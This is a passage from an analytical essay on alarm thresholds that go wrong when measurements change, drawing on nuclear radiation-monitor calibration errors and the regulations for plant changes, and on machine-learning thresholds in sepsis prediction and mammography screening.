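- Between 2 and 4 February 2022 staff recalibrated the detector and corrected the factor. They did not update the database manual in the control room, from which somebody might later take the values.
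- On 6 June 2022 technicians finished repairing the low-range detector, which is a separate channel. They then reloaded the conversion factors for all the monitor's detectors, using values that did not include the February corrections.
- The high-range detector, which had not needed repair, now read 30.5% low. The normal tolerance was 10% either way.
- On 8 September an engineering review of the maintenance paperwork found the wrong factors. NRC put the duration of the error at about 97 days.

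The violation covers only those 97 days. But the reload appears to have restored the factor the plant used before February, which did not match the detector installed in 2005. If so, the high-range channel may have read low for more than sixteen years before a correction that lasted four months.

Officials would have classified the emergency correctly, because classification relied on the stack's mid-range detector, whose factor was correct. The dose projections used the high-range detector and would have been too low, reaching 1,000 millirem only when the correct figure was about 1,440. EPRI notes that the underestimate could have affected the protective actions recommended for people 5 and 10 miles away.

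Waterford had a procedure for controlling the database, but staff had not followed it consistently. After the condenser error, the plant focused on correcting individual values and the steps for replacing detectors, and did not fully examine how it kept the database up to date. When it later compared its copies of the conversion factors, it found that a separate electronic reference set also needed corrections.

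A third error followed in October 2022. As part of the clean-up, the plant had added steps for replacing the detector to the procedure for a main steam line monitor, but left out the calibration that should follow a replacement. Waterford had by then introduced independent technical reviews for changes to calibration methods, but it still allowed editorial corrections through a separate route, and this change did not get a technical review. Technicians replaced the detector on 20 October without calibrating it, and the monitor read 40% low until 10 November. A dose projection based on a reading that low reaches a given level only when the true release is 1.67 times the release that should produce it.

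Waterford's staff now check the database values before and after any work on a monitor, with a second person verifying each line, and audit the change process twice a year. NRC judged the plant's corrective actions sufficient and closed the findings in 2023. But the inspectors objected to one of the plant's plans for proving that its new procedure worked, which was to review the next calibration of a detector of this type. That calibration might be a routine one, in which nobody had replaced a detector, so the review could have passed without testing for the fault.

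### River Bend: five monitors that read low

On 15 August 2023 the NRC issued a notice of violation to River Bend, another Entergy plant in Louisiana, for failing to calibrate its radiation monitors properly. The errors began when the plant replaced detectors, because its calibration procedures and database controls did not ensure that each new detector had the right conversion factor.

As a result, five monitors read low: the primary and secondary monitors on the main plant exhaust, the primary monitors on the fuel building and radwaste building vents, and the monitor on liquid radioactive waste. EPRI describes the emergency action levels for these monitors, up to general emergency, as ineffective. All except the liquid monitor also supplied data for the dose projections.

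River Bend therefore matches the mechanism more closely than Waterford's stack monitor does, because staff would have compared the low readings with emergency thresholds. The main exhaust had two monitors, but both had the wrong calibration, so their readings could have matched and still been wrong, like those of the pressure sensors at Taum Sauk.

### Fifteen findings in ten years

EPRI's December 2023 review covers 15 events over roughly ten years that led to NRC findings or open questions about radiation monitors. The events fall into four groups according to where the problem began.

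| Where the problem began | Events | Plants or cases |
|---|---|---|
| The plant changed the measurement | 5 | Calvert Cliffs, River Bend, two at Waterford, and a vent monitor replacement that proved acceptable |
| Somebody entered wrong thresholds in the procedure | 1 | Vogtle |
| The conversion, threshold or detector arrangement was wrong from the start | 4 | Watts Bar and three others |
| Calibration was overdue or its method was in doubt | 5 | Grand Gulf and four others |

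As far as EPRI's summaries show, none of the 15 involved a temporary instrument. The changes in the first group were permanent replacements or a repair that reloaded old data. Where these changes introduced errors, the usual review either did not happen or did not catch them.

The acceptable replacement shows that such a review has to establish how the new monitor responds to the gases an accident would release. In 2014 a plant replaced its accident-range vent monitors with another manufacturer's model, which had a different detector, calibration and computer. The plant had calibrated the new monitors to a single gas, xenon-133, but an accident releases a mixture that changes quickly in the early phase, and the monitor responds differently to each gas. When inspectors asked how the dose program allowed for this, the plant could not immediately tell them, but it then produced a graph of the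 monitor's response over time for the expected mixtures. The NRC accepted that the readings would represent the release well enough, from a leak of gas out of damaged fuel to a melted core, although for some years the plant had not been able to show this.

At Vogtle in Georgia, the monitors were sound, but the procedure's thresholds for a site area emergency and a general emergency were wrong by a factor of 42. EPRI attributes the error to transposed values. Swapping the two thresholds for a single monitor should produce an error of only about a factor of 10, because the doses that define the two classes differ by that much, so staff may have mixed up values for different monitors. One monitor would then have reached its threshold at 42 times the intended release, and the other at 1/42 of it.

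Watts Bar in Tennessee had used wrong conversion factors for its steam line and condenser exhaust monitors since each reactor started up. A series of calculation errors had made the thresholds too high for all four emergency classes. The plant corrected them in September 2018, more than twenty years after its first reactor began operating. The dose program used the same factors, so its projections were too low, and comparing them with the emergency class would not have exposed the error.

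At another plant, an engineer preparing a spreadsheet in March 2005 made a mistake converting sieverts per second to millirem per hour, which made the thresholds for a site area emergency and a general emergency 60 times too high. The plant's reviewers missed the mistake, and the NRC approved the new scheme with the wrong values. A threshold that is too high delays a declaration, although EPRI's list of lessons describes the danger as over-classification. The site area emergency threshold was meant to correspond to a dose of 100 millirem but would have corresponded to 6,000 millirem, six times the dose for a general emergency. The general emergency threshold would have corresponded to 60,000 millirem.

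Plants found several of these errors during other work. Watts Bar found its wrong factors while preparing to adopt a new edition of the industry's guidance on emergency action levels. The company with the spreadsheet error found it during a fleet-wide review.

#### What the findings had in common

EPRI's committee looked for contributing causes and could assign several to each event. It counted two successive findings at one plant as a single case, leaving 14 cases.

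| Contributing cause | Cases out of 14 |
|---|---|
| No adequate review by the other disciplines or groups affected | 13 |
| Inadequate independent checking | 12 |
| Missed opportunities to find or correct the problem | 10 |
| Inadequate knowledge or experience | 9 |
| Inadequate procedures | 9 |
| Unclear ownership of the system or its software | 8 |
| Inadequate database controls | 3 |

A maintenance meeting in December 2020 illustrates the leading cause. The group took 35 area radiation monitors off their regular maintenance or calibration schedule and moved 16 others to calibration every three years. Nobody from radiation protection, emergency planning or licensing took part. The group did not recognise that operators relied on the monitors in emergencies, and it recorded no technical justification for the change. NRC inspectors later found that the plant had not calibrated any of the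 51 monitors since 2019. All 16 monitors on the three-year schedule had shown a defect or failed a check since July 2019.

Cross-discipline review matters for these monitors because the knowledge is spread across departments. An instrument technician knows how to replace a detector, a health physicist knows what the conversion factor assumes, and an emergency planner knows which thresholds depend on the reading. Many plants have lost the long-serving engineers who understood all three. Some plants now rate the monitoring system as low in importance and no longer assign an engineer to it.

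The figure of 13 out of 14 is limited evidence because the committee assigned causes after the fact, using its own judgement, and did not examine a comparison group of monitor changes that went well. If most successful changes also lacked a cross-discipline review, its absence would explain little. The sample also includes only problems that reached an NRC finding or open question. Seven of the 15 date from 2020 or later, but EPRI notes that the NRC had become more interested in inspecting these systems, so the number of errors may not have risen.

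One of EPRI's recommendations is that technicians should be unable to close a calibration procedure until they have updated the database. If Waterford had worked that way in February 2022, the reload in June would have used the corrected factor. This is true regardless of how reliable the committee's statistics are.

### Is an over-sensitive alarm safe?

The NRC grades inspection findings by colour, rising from green through white and yellow to red (Nuclear News, *Scrutiny of Waterford unit ratcheted up*, 2022). A white finding has low to moderate safety significance and can bring closer oversight, as it did at Waterford.

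Exelon, which operated Calvert Cliffs, argued that its miscalculated thresholds deserved the lowest rating, green. The NRC rated them white. It held that declaring too serious an emergency can cause needless protective actions for the public.

In most engineering, an early alarm is considered the safe kind of error. If a reactor shuts down sooner than necessary, the owner loses some electricity. During a release, declaring an emergency early also gives people more time to leave, and if the release grows, the time lost to a late declaration can't be recovered.

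Applying this to emergency classes is a problem because an early alarm can harm the public. When staff evacuated hospitals and nursing homes near the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, dozens of frail patients died during or soon after the move. According to EPRI's summary, Watts Bar's investigation into its own errors similarly found that emergency planners cannot rely on conservative values as other engineers do, because neither a higher nor a lower value is reliably conservative.

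The NRC has applied this view consistently. Of the 15 events in EPRI's review, the NRC rated nine white. Four of those involved errors that would have made the alarm or dose projection too high, four involved errors that would have made it too low, and the ninth was Vogtle.

A White rating therefore indicates little about how much harm an error could do. In its report on Waterford, NRC explains that it evaluates emergency preparedness deterministically, without a formal risk analysis. The rating depends on which required function had degraded. A reading that was 30.5% low and thresholds that were 60 times too high were both rated White.

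The range of releases that would receive the wrong class is a better guide to the practical danger. For a general emergency at Waterford's condenser exhaust, that range ran from about 570 to 1,000 millirem. The monitor would correctly have shown no general emergency for smaller releases, and larger ones warranted a general emergency anyway. With thresholds 60 times too high, the range ran from 1,000 to 60,000 millirem. If one assumes, for lack of better information, that a release is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range, it is seven to eight times as likely to fall in the second range as in the first. People exposed to a misclassified release in the second range would also face much larger doses without warning.

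A modest error that triggers an alarm early is usually less dangerous than a large error that delays it, so Exelon had a point if that is what it meant. The NRC was still right to reject the idea that an early alarm is harmless, particularly for a general emergency. An unnecessary alert mostly takes up the plant staff's time, but declaring a general emergency leads directly to advice for the public.

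The NRC's case is strongest where the excess reading has no fixed relation to the release. EPRI's example of a detector exposed to background radiation was an accident-range monitor on the system that filters air from the reactor building during an accident. A serious accident would raise that background, so the reading could pass the threshold for a general emergency even if the release from the stack was much smaller than the threshold represents. In 1996 the plant's staff noticed that its safety report described a background suppression feature that had never been installed. They corrected the report but did not change the monitor. When NRC inspectors raised the problem again some twenty years later, staff first evaluated the monitor under normal operating conditions, when the background is low and the fault would barely show.

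Another group of monitors, the high-range ones inside the containment, had read 46 to 128% high since their reactors first started up, because technicians had not calibrated them with the source in a fixed, repeatable position. A high reading on these monitors indicates damage to the reactor. They would have reached their thresholds at 44 to 68% of the intended radiation level. In 2020, the NRC rated this finding white as well.

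Entergy disputed a preliminary white rating for its Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi on different grounds in 2023. Four high-range monitors had failed a sensitivity check at their last two calibrations. According to the NRC, Entergy accepted at a conference with the agency that its calibration procedure was inadequate, but maintained that the monitors could still have identified a general emergency accurately and in time. Entergy showed that the readings had stayed within the manufacturer's 20% tolerance. The plant had added the sensitivity check after an earlier violation, but the check compared the detector's response to a small source held close to it with a figure meant for a uniform field of radiation. The NRC lowered the rating to green, and the plant removed the check.

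## Rules for bypasses, temporary changes and substitute measurements

Waterford had a procedure for controlling its monitor database, and US reactors have had formal rules for plant changes for decades. The rules in force in October 2026, at reactors and in the process industries, generally require a review before staff bypass an instrument or substitute another. They differ on whether anyone must identify which alarm thresholds depend on the affected reading.

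### Process plants

29 CFR 1910.119, a 1992 US workplace-safety rule, covers plants that handle large amounts of listed hazardous chemicals. Before changing equipment or procedures, the employer must establish the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, the necessary revisions to operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform affected workers before the process restarts.

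The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, from review. The exemption makes sense for a valve but is riskier for a sensor, because a level transmitter of the right model can still be programmed with the wrong liquid density. A supervisor who treats the swap as a replacement in kind will skip the review that might have caught the wrong setting.

IEC 61511 (second edition 2016, amended 2017) covers automatic systems that shut a process down when a reading becomes dangerous. Designers must specify in advance how staff will control and later clear each bypass. The process may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that the compensating measures reduce the risk enough.

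A time limit matters because the substitute is usually less reliable than the system it replaces. Suppose an automatic shutdown fails on 1 occasion in 100, and an operator watching a gauge in its place would fail on 1 in 10. Four days of bypass in a year would raise the average chance of failure by about 10%, and thirty days would raise it by about 74%.

ISA-18.2 (second edition, 2016) and the closely related international standard IEC 62682 (second edition, 2022) cover alarms that require an operator's response. Under both, a team records each alarm's purpose and threshold, what the operator should do and how much time there is to do it. Maintenance staff need authorisation to take an alarm out of service, and an interim alarm can replace it. Changing a threshold requires a change review. But if a technician changes only the sensor, the alarm's record stays the same, so these standards depend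 on somebody recognising the sensor change as a change to the alarm.

### US reactors

At US reactors, 10 CFR 50.59 governs changes to equipment and procedures that the plant's safety analysis report describes. The plant may make such a change on its own authority unless the change meets one of eight criteria, such as causing more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident. Under industry guidance that the NRC endorses, staff assess the risk of temporary alterations for maintenance under a separate maintenance rule, and carry out a 50.59 review only if they expect the alteration to stay for more than 90 days with the reactor at power. A borrowed monitor could therefore stay in place for two months without a 50.59 review.

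None of the eight criteria mentions emergency thresholds. Those thresholds belong to the emergency plan, and a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.54(q), requires the plant to keep that plan effective and evaluate each proposed change to it. NRC's *Emergency Action Level and Emergency Plan Changes* (2016), a procedure for inspectors, defines a reduction in effectiveness as a loss of capability to perform an emergency planning function. A plant needs the agency's approval before it makes a change that reduces effectiveness.

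Under NRC's draft guide for plants, *Guidance on Making Changes to Emergency Plans for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2015), the evaluation must end in a yes or a no, with no category for minor reductions. In one example, a plant wants to replace its full-time fire department with a brigade whose members have other duties, backed by a fire department farther away. Firefighting would be slower, so the plant needs approval. A favourable 50.59 review of the same work doesn't affect the answer. NRC issued the final version in July 2016.

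Under 50.54(q), a "change" is an action that modifies the emergency plan. If a technician replaces a monitor and the text of the plan stays the same, staff may not realize there is anything to evaluate. If the threshold no longer works, the plant is still breaking the rule, because it must keep the plan effective, but someone has to notice the problem. NRC inspectors review every change to an emergency action level, but that review doesn't cover a new detector if the action level stays the same.

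The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, publishes NEI 99-01, a guide to writing emergency action levels. In revision 7, NEI (2024) expanded the guidance on instruments, drawing partly on past NRC findings, and added a section on checking the calibration and maintenance of instruments that supply dose projections. NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) endorsed the revision that September. Endorsement makes the guide an acceptable method, but plants don't have to adopt it, and a plant must get a licence amendment before changing its whole scheme. The new instrument guidance is for the people who write a scheme, so a technician who later replaces a detector may never read it.

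### One temporary change, from request to removal

Suppose the monitor on a reactor's vent fails. The replacement part will take three weeks to arrive, but the plant has a spare monitor of another make.

1. A technician requests the change, naming the failed instrument, the proposed substitute and the reason.
2. Engineers review the risk. **This is where someone should ask which thresholds use the reading.** For this monitor the list might include a control-room alarm, a signal that closes the vent and the thresholds for three emergency classes. The dose projection program also needs the reading.
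3. Staff choose the substitute measurement. For each item on the list they calculate a new threshold or find another way to get the same protection.
4. They set an expiry date, after which somebody has to renew the change or end it.
5. The shift supervisor tells the operators about the substitute and gives them the new thresholds. If the notice mentions only a temporary monitor, operators will go on using the old numbers.
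6. When the part arrives, technicians remove the substitute, restore the thresholds and test the repaired monitor from the detector through to the alarm.

Reinstalling the original monitor can go wrong in the same way as installing the spare. If staff lowered the alarm threshold from 1,000 to 700 to suit the spare and forget to restore it, the alarm will sound at a true value of 700. The expiry date should therefore apply to the temporary threshold as well as to the temporary monitor.

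No rule covered here requires the question in step 2 in every case.

| Rule or guide | When someone has to consider the threshold | What it leaves to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 29 CFR 1910.119 | Only as part of the general review of safety and procedures | Whether any threshold is affected, and whether the change is a replacement in kind |
| IEC 61511 | When staff bypass a safety function | Other alarms that use the same sensor |
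| ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | When staff change an alarm or take it out of service | Whether a sensor change counts as an alarm change |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Only if the threshold bears on one of the eight criteria | Emergency thresholds |
| 10 CFR 50.54(q) | When the emergency plan changes | Whether an equipment change affects the plan |
| NEI 99-01, revision 7 | When the plant writes its action levels | Later repairs and substitutions |

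The emergency-plan rule comes closest because it makes the plant responsible for the result whether or not anyone asked. For a three-week substitution, however, the rule's only effect may be that the plant receives a violation afterwards.

### Samples every 12 hours and a threshold of 15 minutes

When a US plant has no spare monitor, a common provision in its manual for routine radioactive releases lets a release continue without its monitor if staff take a sample by hand at least every 12 hours and analyse it within 24 hours. This is a reasonable substitute for routine purposes because many of the limits on routine releases apply to the dose that accumulates over a quarter or a year, and two samples a day give a fair estimate of the total if the release is steady.

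The emergency threshold requires something much faster. In revisions 6 and 7, an alert applies when the monitor reads above its threshold for 15 minutes or longer. The threshold corresponds to a dose of 10 millirem at or beyond a point such as the site boundary. Staff have 15 minutes to assess and declare an emergency once the indications are available, and under NRC guidance they should make that assessment while they wait to see whether the reading persists. With a working monitor, they would therefore declare the alert about 15 minutes after the reading crossed the threshold.

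With sampling, a release that starts at a random time and continues will go on for an average of six hours, and at most twelve, before the next sample is taken. If the laboratory takes an hour to analyze the sample, staff will learn of the release an average of seven hours after it began, and at most thirteen. If the analysis takes the full 24 hours that the provision allows, they may not learn of it for 36 hours.

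A short release can also end before anyone takes a sample. If it lasts $d$ hours, and $d$ is less than 12, the chance that a sample catches it is $d/12$.

| Duration of the release | Chance that a sample catches it |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2% |
| 1 hour | 8% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 12 hours or more | 100% |

More frequent sampling wouldn't solve this. Even if the laboratory could analyse a sample in 10 minutes, staff would have to take one every 5 minutes, or 288 a day instead of two, to have a result within 15 minutes of the start of any release.

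NEI reached a similar conclusion about liquid releases. Under revision 6, a sample of liquid waste alone could trigger an alert. NEI removed that threshold in revision 7, partly because collecting and analysing a sample may take several hours, too long for the 15-minute assessment period. NEI also argued that a liquid release large enough to matter would require far more radioactivity than normal operation provides, and that an event that could supply it, such as fuel damage, would already have brought the plant to another action level.

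The same argument partly covers the vent. If the fuel is damaged, other instruments should show it, and staff can classify the emergency from the state of the reactor, although that doesn't reveal every release. They can also send a team to measure radiation at the site boundary, or project the dose from the actual weather and plant conditions. NEI prefers such a projection to the precalculated monitor threshold when both are available. However, the projection program normally takes its release rate from the vent monitor, so if the monitor fails, staff can lose both the threshold and the projection's main input.

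A better substitute would be a second monitor on the same vent, or a portable detector placed against the duct, with a threshold calculated for that position and someone reading it every few minutes. The plant would still need the 12-hour samples for its routine records. If the reviewers in step 2 list only the release rule, they will approve the samples as a sufficient substitute.

### Does every small change need a review?

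Operators have a good argument against strict review of small changes. A repaired monitor stays out of service until the paperwork is signed, and in the meantime the plant relies on samples that can't trigger a classification in time. Engineers who spend a day on a trivial swap also have less time for difficult ones.

The evidence for this argument mostly concerns design changes, not monitor repairs. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a broad revision of its reactor rules proposed in July 2026, describes how the builders of Vogtle's two newest reactors needed licence amendments to change design information of minimal safety significance, which burdened both the company and the agency. The agency also accepts that 50.59 can discourage plants from adopting better methods of analysis, because the switch may require an amendment. Power Magazine's *NRC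 Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports the agency's view that more flexibility could avoid construction delays without affecting safety.

Regulators argue for reviewing each change because the amount of work involved doesn't reliably predict the effect on an alarm. At Waterford, reloading a database made a working detector misread. Small losses can also add up. Suppose operators need 5 minutes to classify an emergency, and five successive changes add 2 minutes each. Each change looks negligible compared with the previous version of the plan, but together they raise the total to the full 15 minutes allowed. This is a good reason for the NRC to require plants to compare each change with the last plan it approved.

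A rough calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose a review keeps a monitor out of service for two extra days. Without the review, a fraction $p$ of monitors return with a wrong reading that lasts 97 days, as Waterford's did. Let $w$ be the harm from a day of wrong readings relative to a day with no monitor at all. If the review catches every error, it is worth the delay when

$$97\,p\,w > 2$$

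If a wrong reading is as bad as no reading, the review is worthwhile when more than about 2% of unreviewed changes would go wrong. If a wrong reading is only a tenth as bad, the figure is about 21%. $p$ can't be estimated from EPRI's cases, because they leave out most of the changes that went well.

But much of the delay is avoidable. In the three-week example, engineers could finish the review while the part is on its way. If the plant keeps a list of the thresholds that use each instrument, answering the question in step 2 takes minutes. It would then make sense to ask the question about every change and reserve the full review for instruments with thresholds on the list. Regulators would have a check on each change, and operators could return most monitors to service without waiting for a committee. If an entry were missing, a change could skip a review it needed, so the plant would have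 to maintain the list as carefully as the database of conversion factors.

The July proposal would relax some reviews but leave this one mostly unchanged. Under 50.59, plants could use a calculated change in the frequency of core damage and of large early releases to show that a modification adds no more than a minimal risk. A misreading vent monitor would barely affect that calculation, because it neither damages the core nor opens the containment. The danger is limited because the plant's risk model would have to cover the proposed change fully, and plants would still have to evaluate changes to emergency classification and assessment for any reduction in effectiveness. A monitor swap that doesn't change the emergency plan's text could still escape both reviews, as it can today.

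The proposal would also end the requirement that people with no direct responsibility for the emergency programme review all of it at least every 24 months. The agency considers these independent reviews redundant because its own oversight examines the same things. The error in Waterford's condenser monitor gives that view some support, since it lasted long enough for at least five such reviews to fall due.

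According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), comments on the proposal were due by 31 August. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so the existing requirements still apply. If the independent reviews end, more will depend on NRC inspectors. The agency has been losing staff faster than usual. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell, who told Congress in May that those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

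## Fixed alarm thresholds in machine learning, 2015 to 2024

A company that runs machine-learning systems may have hundreds of models in use, and engineers may retrain any of them at any time, whereas a nuclear plant has a few dozen radiation monitors and a rulebook for changing them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), which lists maintenance problems met at Google, briefly discusses thresholds. To choose a threshold, such as the score at which an email is marked as spam, a team typically tries several values and keeps the one that best balances missed cases against false alarms, often setting it by hand. When the team later retrains the model on new data, the scores change and the old threshold may no longer be valid.

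Resetting many thresholds by hand is slow and error-prone, so the paper proposes having software choose them. After each retraining, the model scores labelled examples held back from training, and the software picks the threshold that performs best on them.

This remedy only works if the held-back examples came through the same measurement chain as the live cases. If a data supplier changes a field, the stored examples still contain the old version, and the software will fit a threshold to a measurement that no longer exists. If nobody retrains the model, the procedure doesn't run. The paper is a report of experience and gives no figures for how often thresholds go wrong.

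Sculley and colleagues do discuss changed inputs elsewhere in the paper. A model trained on a miscalibrated input learns to compensate for the error. If the input's owners correct it without telling anyone, the model goes on compensating and its predictions suddenly change. Something similar happened at Taum Sauk, where accurate new gauges removed a margin that the old gauge's error had provided. Sculley and colleagues suggest using a frozen copy of the input until someone has checked the new version. They also warn about systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. If an alarm is one of those systems, the people who retrain the model don't know there is a threshold to reset.

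### What a score of 0.6 means

If a model's scores are accurate probabilities, 60 of every 100 patients who score 0.6 have the condition. But the score depends on how common the condition was in the training data. Let $s$ be the score and $\pi$ the share of training cases with the condition. Let $\Lambda$ be the strength of the evidence in a patient's record, meaning how many times more common such a record is among people with the condition than among people without it. Then

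$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\Lambda$$

Suppose engineers first train the model on a set in which half the patients are ill. A patient with $\Lambda = 1.5$ then scores 0.6, the alarm threshold. After they retrain it on the hospital's complete records, in which 10% are ill, the same patient scores 0.14. Reaching the unchanged threshold now takes $\Lambda = 13.5$, which is nine times as much evidence.

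A new laboratory method can change a model's scores without retraining. In a hypothetical example, a model with score $s$ adds 0.5 to the logarithm of the odds, $s/(1-s)$, for each unit of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The laboratory then buys an analyser that reads 25% higher than the old one. A patient who would have measured 4 units now measures 5, which raises the score from 0.50 to 0.62. If the threshold is 0.6, the alarm now sounds for a patient who would have been below the threshold with the old analyser.

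The new analyser reads lactate 25% higher than the old one, which adds 0.125 to the log-odds for a patient with a lactate of 1 unit and 1.0 for a patient at 8 units. Because the increase varies with the lactate level, no single new threshold can restore the old alarm for every patient, but dividing the new readings by 1.25 does.

### Changed patients and changed records

If sicker patients arrive while the model and the laboratory stay the same, more alarms sound because more patients have readings above the threshold. The monitor is still working correctly, as it is when a stack releases more gas. One can distinguish this from a change in the measurement by checking whether the same patient in the same condition would still get the same score. The score would stay the same after an influx of sicker patients, but generally not after a retraining or a new analyser.

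The hospital may want a new threshold in either situation. Its staff may be unable to respond to twice as many alarms, even accurate ones, or a new disease may produce the readings that trigger the alarm in patients without the condition it was meant to detect. But there is something in the chain to repair only if the measurement has changed.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) tested a model at the University of Michigan that predicts a hospital-acquired gut infection. It similarly separates "temporal shift" (changes in patients and clinical routines) from "infrastructure shift" (differences between the data pipeline used to develop a model and the live one). A change in clinical routine can fit either category. If doctors start ordering a lactate test for every patient with a fever, the model receives numbers where it used to receive blanks. The same patient can then get a different score,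 even though the software and the laboratory have not changed.

### Sepsis alarms and the first COVID-19 wave

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018, the medical-records software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses said they were getting too many.

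Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They used a threshold of 6 throughout and allowed at most one alert per patient per day.

| Daily figures for all 24 hospitals | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
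| Alerts | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of their healthier patients. That explains part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts, but not the rise in the number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have reached only 14% and the count would have stayed at 953. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from something else, such as sicker patients or a change in what staff recorded.

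The study can't show which explanation is right, because Wong and colleagues did not check whether the patients with alerts had sepsis. They report no change to the model or its data feeds, so a change in the cases is the more natural explanation. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave died or went to intensive care, and many of the alerts may have been accurate. Even so, Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection, and those routines may not suit COVID-19.

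*Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a 2024 review, states as fact that a widely used sepsis system had to go offline because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics. A count of alerts can't establish that this was the cause. That would require the diagnoses of the patients who set off alerts and a check that the model still gave old records the same scores as before.

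The alarm had also performed poorly before the pandemic. A Michigan team examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, 2,552 of them involving sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, or 33%. The 24-hospital study's 9% is lower than this 18% partly because it counts patients per day, not per stay. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, staff would have needed to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

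The team also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. This gave the model credit for predicting what a doctor already suspected. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

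The alarm was wrong from the first day, as the thresholds at Watts Bar were, because Epic had tested the score against one meaning of sepsis and the hospital cared about another. Nobody had replaced part of this measurement chain. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which tested the model in two county emergency departments, is one of several outside evaluations that found it weak.

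### A scanner upgrade in Scotland

A breast-screening programme in north-east Scotland provides a much better example of a changed measurement. Researchers ran 55,916 screening examinations from 2016 to 2019 through Mia, a commercial AI program that gives each one a score between 0 and 1. If the score is at or above a threshold, Mia recommends recalling the woman for more tests. The vendor's standard threshold was 0.1117, but the vendor had not evaluated Mia on the model of scanner used in these examinations. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%.

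The vendor calculated a local threshold of 0.2938 from a sample of the Scottish images. The researchers then noticed that the recall rate on each of four scanners jumped on a particular date. Mia would have recalled 8 to 13% of women in a typical month before the jump and 24 to 39% afterwards. The AI program had not changed, but information stored with the images showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the scanners' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

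A change in the women screened is very unlikely to explain the jump, because the upgrades took place on different dates and the change would have had to happen abruptly at four scanners, each time on the date of the upgrade. The first human reader's monthly recall rate also stayed between about 3 and 8%, with no comparable jump. The upgrade changed the images in a way that moved the program's scores but hardly affected the radiologists' decisions.

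The vendor then supplied one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. With these, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women in the test set and found 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had detected. At the vendor's standard threshold, it would have found 298 but recalled 48.3% of the women. The upgraded scanners had produced so few images of cancers that the researchers had to provide 35 more to make the second threshold reliable. The test was retrospective, so the faulty threshold caused no needless recalls.

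Published cases in which a new laboratory assay caused a hospital alarm to fail are harder to find. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes drug alerts that failed, but because of mistakes in their own rules. One hospital's alert for patients on two blood thinners did not cover pairs taken by different routes, so it did not fire when a patient on pills also received injections. Errors from a new assay may be harder to notice because, when a laboratory replaces its only analyser, every patient's results change on the same day and there is no second analyser to compare them with.

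### Revised models and thresholds reset in use

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used fixed coefficients, while the second trains on each hospital's own records. The second version also uses a clinical definition of sepsis that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. A score of 20 at two hospitals therefore comes from two different models.

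*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits. The study calculated the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each of four health systems.

| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% | False-positive rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% |
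| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The systems differ in their patients, how quickly they run blood tests, and local training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these.

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used it, but more than 100 still ran the original and will need new thresholds when they switch. Both versions score from 0 to 100, so a hospital could easily keep its old threshold of 6 without noticing that a score of 6 no longer means the same thing.

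The best recent account of resetting thresholds during live operation is *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The team ran Google's mammography program at 12 London sites in 2023 without showing its results to the people making decisions. They had set the thresholds using images from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, the program's recall rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team raised the thresholds, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

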